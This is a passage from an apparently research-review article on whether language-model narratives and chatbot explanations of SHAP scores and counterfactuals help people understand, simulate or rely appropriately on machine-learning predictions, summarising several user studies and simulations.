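| SHAP scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
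| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full system raised recognition by 37 percentage points for SHAP scores and 44 for ICE curves. Its gains over stating the limits alone were 16 and 26 points. All four differences are statistically significant.

People did better with the chatbots on the four questions that the explanation could answer, which suggests that they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. For SHAP scores, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% without a chatbot to 80.4% with the full system, and for ICE curves it rose by 13 points. Xuan and colleagues also report results for all ten questions together. Two of the three combined results for SHAP are about five points higher than the separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions imply, so the separate results are safer to rely on.

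Part of the gain over the group without a chatbot may come from extra practice, since that group finished in 10 minutes on average and the others took about 16. Practice can't explain the full system's advantage over the chatbot that only stated the limits, because those two groups spent almost the same time. The online study did not test a chatbot that offers a second explanation without stating the limits, so the evidence that this doesn't work comes only from the nine interviews.

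People rated the explanations about equally easy to understand in all three conditions, although their ability to recognise the limits differed greatly, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem. Questions that went beyond the explanation on screen were also common in ordinary use, making up 77.5% of what people asked the two chatbots, by a language model's count.

Even with the full system, people failed to recognise more than a third of the questions that the explanation couldn't answer. The test may also have favoured the system, because the system's written entries include mistakes that came up in the interviews, and the test questions covered the same kinds of mistake. A bank that used other explanation methods would have to find out how its customers misread them before it could write its own entries.

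## Do the explanations help readers predict the model or decide better?

Most readers like explanations in prose, and lay readers seem to understand attribution scores better when a language model puts them into words. There is much less evidence that such explanations improve decisions. In two trials with 626 people in total, explanations led people to follow a model's predictions more often, including wrong ones, but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. Explanations can help people predict a model's answers, though the gain depends heavily on the form of the explanation and the reader.

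### What readers say

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023, later published in *Decision Support Systems*), Martens, Hinns and colleagues used GPT-4 to write two kinds of narrative and ran four surveys on them. SHAPstories put SHAP scores into prose. CFstories do the same for image counterfactuals, which a program finds by blurring parts of an image until the classifier's prediction changes.

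The CFstories survey used images that a classifier had mislabelled. In one, the classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the prediction. GPT-4's explanation was that the cloud might have looked like a missile's trail. Each of 82 lay people wrote a two-line explanation of the mistake and then compared it with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time. When GPT-4 had to guess from a description of the image, without a counterfactual, the figure was still 66.8%, so most of the appeal did not depend on evidence about the classifier. People spent about 5 seconds judging each explanation, which left little time to check it.

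Martens and colleagues surveyed 66 lay people and 36 data scientists about SHAPstories. The narratives explained predictions about football awards, students' results and credit applications. The data scientists answered some questions twice, once about their own use and once about a general audience.

| Share who agreed | Lay readers | Data scientists, own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
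|---|---|---|---|
| The narrative is convincing | 93.2% | 77.8% | – |
| It is easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| It makes me more confident that I understand | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| It helps me understand faster | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| I would like to use it | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

Most data scientists saw the narratives as meant for other people. Six said the text mostly repeated the chart, and five said it made assumptions that went beyond the scores. Doctors seem to share the general preference for plainer formats. Barbu and colleagues cite a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated clinician-friendly explanations higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust and usability.

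### Why approval does not measure understanding

The lay readers in the SHAPstories survey saw the narrative and the case's features, but not the SHAP scores. They could have noticed a false detail, such as when one of the paper's sample narratives says a loan applicant lives in "their own house" but the data list the home as rented. They couldn't have noticed that a narrative had reversed the sign of a SHAP score, so when they called a narrative convincing, they were rating its plausibility.

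People can also be satisfied with explanations they can't use. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with puzzles. Some participants received actionable explanations, which they could apply to the task. Others received placebic ones, which the same team's *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) defines as responses that look explanatory but fail to improve understanding. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in their ratings of how much the explanations explained, but the group with actionable explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles. Placebic explanations were also not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so the satisfaction questions may have been insensitive, which would be another reason not to rely on them.

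The iFlip user study also collected only ratings. In the Explanation Navigator trial, people's ratings did not indicate how often they failed to notice an explanation's limits.

The fourth survey by Martens and colleagues is better evidence because it tested comprehension. Sixty-eight laypeople answered four questions about credit assessments, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart.

| Question | With narrative | With SHAP chart |
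|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reason for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The 50-point gap on the first question may be partly because the prompt told GPT-4 to end every narrative with a summary, so people could look for the answer that resembled it. Xuan and colleagues class questions like the second as unanswerable from SHAP scores. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some of the differences may come from easier cases. Even so, the survey suggests that many lay readers can't find the main reasons in a SHAP chart and that prose helps them do so.

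In the last row, which covers decisions, the narratives made no difference. That row measures how often people agreed with the model, so it can't show whether they decided well.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Simulatability is a more demanding test than approval. The simplest measure of it is the gain in a predictor's score:

$$\Delta = \text{score with the explanation} - \text{score without it}$$

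*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of this kind, asked two small language models yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas and hiring. GPT-4 then estimated how likely a model was to say yes to a new question, after reading ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations. The explanations were rationales, counterfactuals and two kinds of attribution. Averaged over all topics, none of them led to better predictions than the same ten examples without explanations.

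Mills and colleagues chose questions without objective answers. If the target model were answering calculus problems, a good lesson on calculus would help GPT-4 predict the target's answers, because the target would usually be right. The lesson would score well as an explanation even though it contained no information about the target.

This problem matters for a larger comparison, Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026). It used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage, and some of the questions can't be answered from the passage. The target model answered both questions in each pair. GPT-5-mini then predicted the target's second answer from the passage, both questions and the target's first answer. In the second round, it also received an explanation of the first answer.

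Some of the explanations came from an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and records how the answer changes. A fixed template introduced the top-ranked sentence with wording such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the evidence as one fluent sentence, with instructions to add nothing. Other explanations came from the target models themselves, which wrote either a rationale after answering or step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought) before answering. The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points.

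| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Evidence rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The rewritten evidence read better than the template but was far less useful, which should worry anyone who builds narratives. Hong and Roth conclude that simulatability depends on the information in an explanation, not its fluency. But the rewriter was supposed to keep the information the same, so something must have been lost, perhaps the exact wording of the passage. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced the earlier predictor for Llama, the rewritten evidence added only 0.6 points, while chain-of-thought added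 17.9.

Chain-of-thought produced the largest gains, but much of its content was about the passage. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the target would give a date. The target's reasoning included a fact that a careful reader could have learned from the passage, which was that it did not mention the Eastern office. With this reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the target would decline to answer.

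Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain was specific to one model by using one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of Mistral's and Qwen's by an average of 18.2. This comparison exaggerates the difference, possibly because Llama's answers left more room for improvement. Mistral's and Qwen's own reasoning improved predictions of their answers by an average of 20.3 points, so Llama's reasoning provided about nine-tenths of that benefit. Mayne and colleagues found a similar proportion when they swapped explanations between models.

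In a second test, Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each target, with or without the target's explanations in the training data, so no predictor read the explanations. Only chain-of-thought consistently improved the imitation. The quoted sentences, which had helped GPT-5-mini so much, did not reliably help.

### Narratives about the wrong week

Hong and Roth's explanations concerned answers to reading questions. Lukassen and colleagues tested narratives of SHAP scores for the household electricity forecasts described at the start. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives for 60 weeks of forecasts and also acted as the readers. They made 2,730 judgements across five experiments, and they were always given the forecast and the input features. The table shows how often those judgements were correct in the comparisons that isolate the narrative's effect.

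| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. The same, with a narrative about the right week | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 2. The same, with a narrative about the wrong week | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| 3. Predict how the forecast moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
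| 5. Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5. Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the fourth task, the narratives accompanied only the earlier weeks. None of the differences in the first four tasks is statistically significant.

For the wrong-case control in the second experiment, Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the narratives so that each described a different week from the one being judged. If readers benefit from a narrative's content, a narrative about the wrong week should help less. Accuracy was about the same in all three conditions. Average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one.

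Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence, whatever the text was about. The evidence is suggestive but thin. Confidence rose significantly with the right narrative, but the rise with the wrong one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). Both rises were also small. In the first experiment, the SHAP scores and accuracy figures raised confidence from 3.33 to 3.81, and then adding a narrative made no significant difference.

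In the fifth experiment, narratives made simulated readers more likely to trust forecasts based on bad data. The researchers corrupted the record of past electricity use, making it too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, then reran the forecasting model and SHAP. The new scores were correct for the corrupted inputs, and the narratives described them as if nothing were wrong. The simulated readers accepted 70% of these forecasts as reliable without a narrative and 85% with one.

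A narrative roughly tripled the odds that a reader would call a forecast reliable, whether the data were normal or corrupted. Lukassen and colleagues describe this as narratives hiding the model's failure, but their estimates fit a simpler description, that narratives reassured readers in both cases. On normal forecasts the effect looks like a slight improvement because "reliable" is the right answer, so a test that used only normal data would have missed the problem.

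These experiments do not rule out a benefit from narratives. In the fourth experiment, narratives multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.86, but the 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 4.61, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate harm to a very large benefit. In the first experiment, the estimate is 0.83, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.48.

Using language models as simulated readers may also have hidden a benefit of the narratives. In the comparisons above, these readers had the table of SHAP scores whether or not they had a narrative. A language model can read the table easily, so the narrative is mostly a paraphrase for it, but the intended users often can't read the table.

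### Can a language model stand in for a reader?

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, set out when a simulated reader will put two explanations in the same order as people would. Let $\mu_H(i)$ be people's average score with explanation *i*, and let $\epsilon(i)$ be the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. If people do better with explanation *i* than with *j*, the language model is certain to agree when

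$$|\epsilon(i) - \epsilon(j)| < |\mu_H(i) - \mu_H(j)|$$

The language model can therefore score much higher than people and still be useful for comparing the two explanations, as long as the gap is about the same with both. Suppose people answer 40% of questions correctly with a SHAP table and 60% with a narrative, while a language model answers 70% correctly with either. The model outscores people by 30 points with the table but by only 10 with the narrative, so the simulation misses the narrative's 20-point benefit.

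Kenny and colleagues recreated five human studies with 14 language models. The studies covered tasks such as learning a rule from explained examples, deciding whether to follow a model's advice, and choosing a film. They measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when the language model ranks the conditions in the same order as people did and −1 when it reverses that order. The average was 0.65, with Gemma 3 27B lowest at 0.31 and GPT-5 mini highest at 0.88.

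That result is limited evidence because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three has a ρ of at least 0.5 half the time. Results also varied by task. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order perfectly in two studies but scored −0.5 in a third, where the task was to improve a classifier. In a text-classification task, the language models did so well without explanations that adding them could help only a little. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated readers alongside user tests, mainly to compare clearly different types of explanation.

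Even a correct ranking doesn't measure the size of an effect, and one experiment suggests that simulated readers can greatly exaggerate it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (January 2026) had language models predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, before and after seeing GPT-4's explanation of an earlier answer. Twenty-eight people did the same with a subset of the questions.

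The explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. In the full experiment, the explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger of two language-model judges and 30 points for the weaker. Some of the difference between people and the language models may arise because the models could decline to guess and people could not. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

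The participants' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. If the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, they had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police officers' work to be dangerous.

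### What happens when people decide

Trials with people avoid these problems and also measure whether people know when to follow a prediction, which simulatability leaves out. Following a wrong prediction is called over-reliance.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a pre-registered trial with 320 people. GPT-4o predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold, with an accuracy of about 67% to 76%. Participants saw the prediction either alone or with a narrative that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

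The narratives had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral narratives than with none, but the extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because it put them off. An unplanned analysis compared right and wrong predictions. When shown only the prediction, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Narratives raised the rate for wrong predictions at least as much as for right ones, so the extra reliance did not improve people's decisions. Unlike the participants in Hong and Roth's experiment, these people did not become noticeably worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

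In that trial, GPT-4o explained its own predictions without attribution scores. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) instead used explanations from established methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw a model's prediction and could change their minds. One group got no explanations. The other groups could explore them through a dashboard, a scripted chatbot, a scripted chatbot that referred back to the participant's own reasons, or a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

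| Explanations from | Final agreement with the model | Switched to the model's right answer | Kept their own right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot with the user's reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

The third and fourth columns cover only cases where the participant's first decision differed from the model's prediction. With any kind of explanation, people became much more likely to abandon a correct decision, which cancelled most of the gain from correcting wrong ones. The differences in accuracy are not significant, and every group did worse than the model alone, which was right 70% of the time.

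People who used the GPT-4 chatbot kept their own correct answers significantly less often than people who used the dashboard. They were also significantly worse than the other explanation groups at naming the most important features according to SHAP, although they averaged 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. The figures for keeping a correct answer are rough because the model was wrong on only three of the ten applications.

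A trial in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern. Natural-language explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which is not a significant change. Overall, people relied on the advice appropriately 2 to 4 percentage points more often. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. When advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will increase how often they rely on it appropriately.

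One trial contradicts this pattern. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and a model that answered 60% of them correctly.

| Support | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
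| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the language model's explanations helped people both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Assuming 60% of the model's answers were right in the trial too, people who saw the explanations answered about 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% for people who saw only the prediction. Those with explanations still failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

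The type of task may explain the conflict. A bad explanation can expose a bad answer to an LSAT question because the question contains everything needed to check the argument, whereas a loan application doesn't contain the facts that would show whether the applicant will repay. People may also benefit from evidence they can check themselves. In a fact-checking experiment that Sun describes, 208 people overwhelmingly rated the underlying evidence as more useful than the explanations, whether or not the system's advice was correct. Those who said they relied more on the system tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the evidence.

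The trials that found no gain in accuracy broadly agree with the simulations by Lukassen and colleagues, in which simulated readers also became more accepting without becoming more accurate. The LSAT trial and the comprehension survey show benefits that did not appear in those simulations.

### Proposed remedies

Lukassen and colleagues recommend testing narratives on real tasks that include unusual inputs before anyone uses them. They also suggest warning readers about unusual inputs separately from the narrative, and preferably before it, so that readers don't miss the warning in fluent prose. Their other proposals aim to make readers think harder, for example by having them commit to an answer first or showing them an opposing argument. They tested none of these, but other studies provide some evidence.

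Information about uncertainty has had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which it improved people's decisions compared with a prediction alone. In the LSAT trial, showing the probability led people to correct more of the model's mistakes but also to reject more of its right answers, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

In the loan trial, every participant committed to an answer first, but this did not prevent over-reliance. One chatbot also compared the three features a participant had named with those the model had used, in the hope that people would notice disagreements. Trust and appropriate reliance did not differ significantly between this chatbot and the ordinary scripted one.

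Showing people arguments for and against an answer looks somewhat more promising. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read only the argument in favour. But they also accepted fewer right answers, and chance could explain both differences.

Plain warnings may help too. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen tended to improve appropriate reliance on a language model's answers. Other interventions reduced over-reliance but made people slower to decide. The Explanation Navigator trial did not test whether its more specific warnings led to better decisions.
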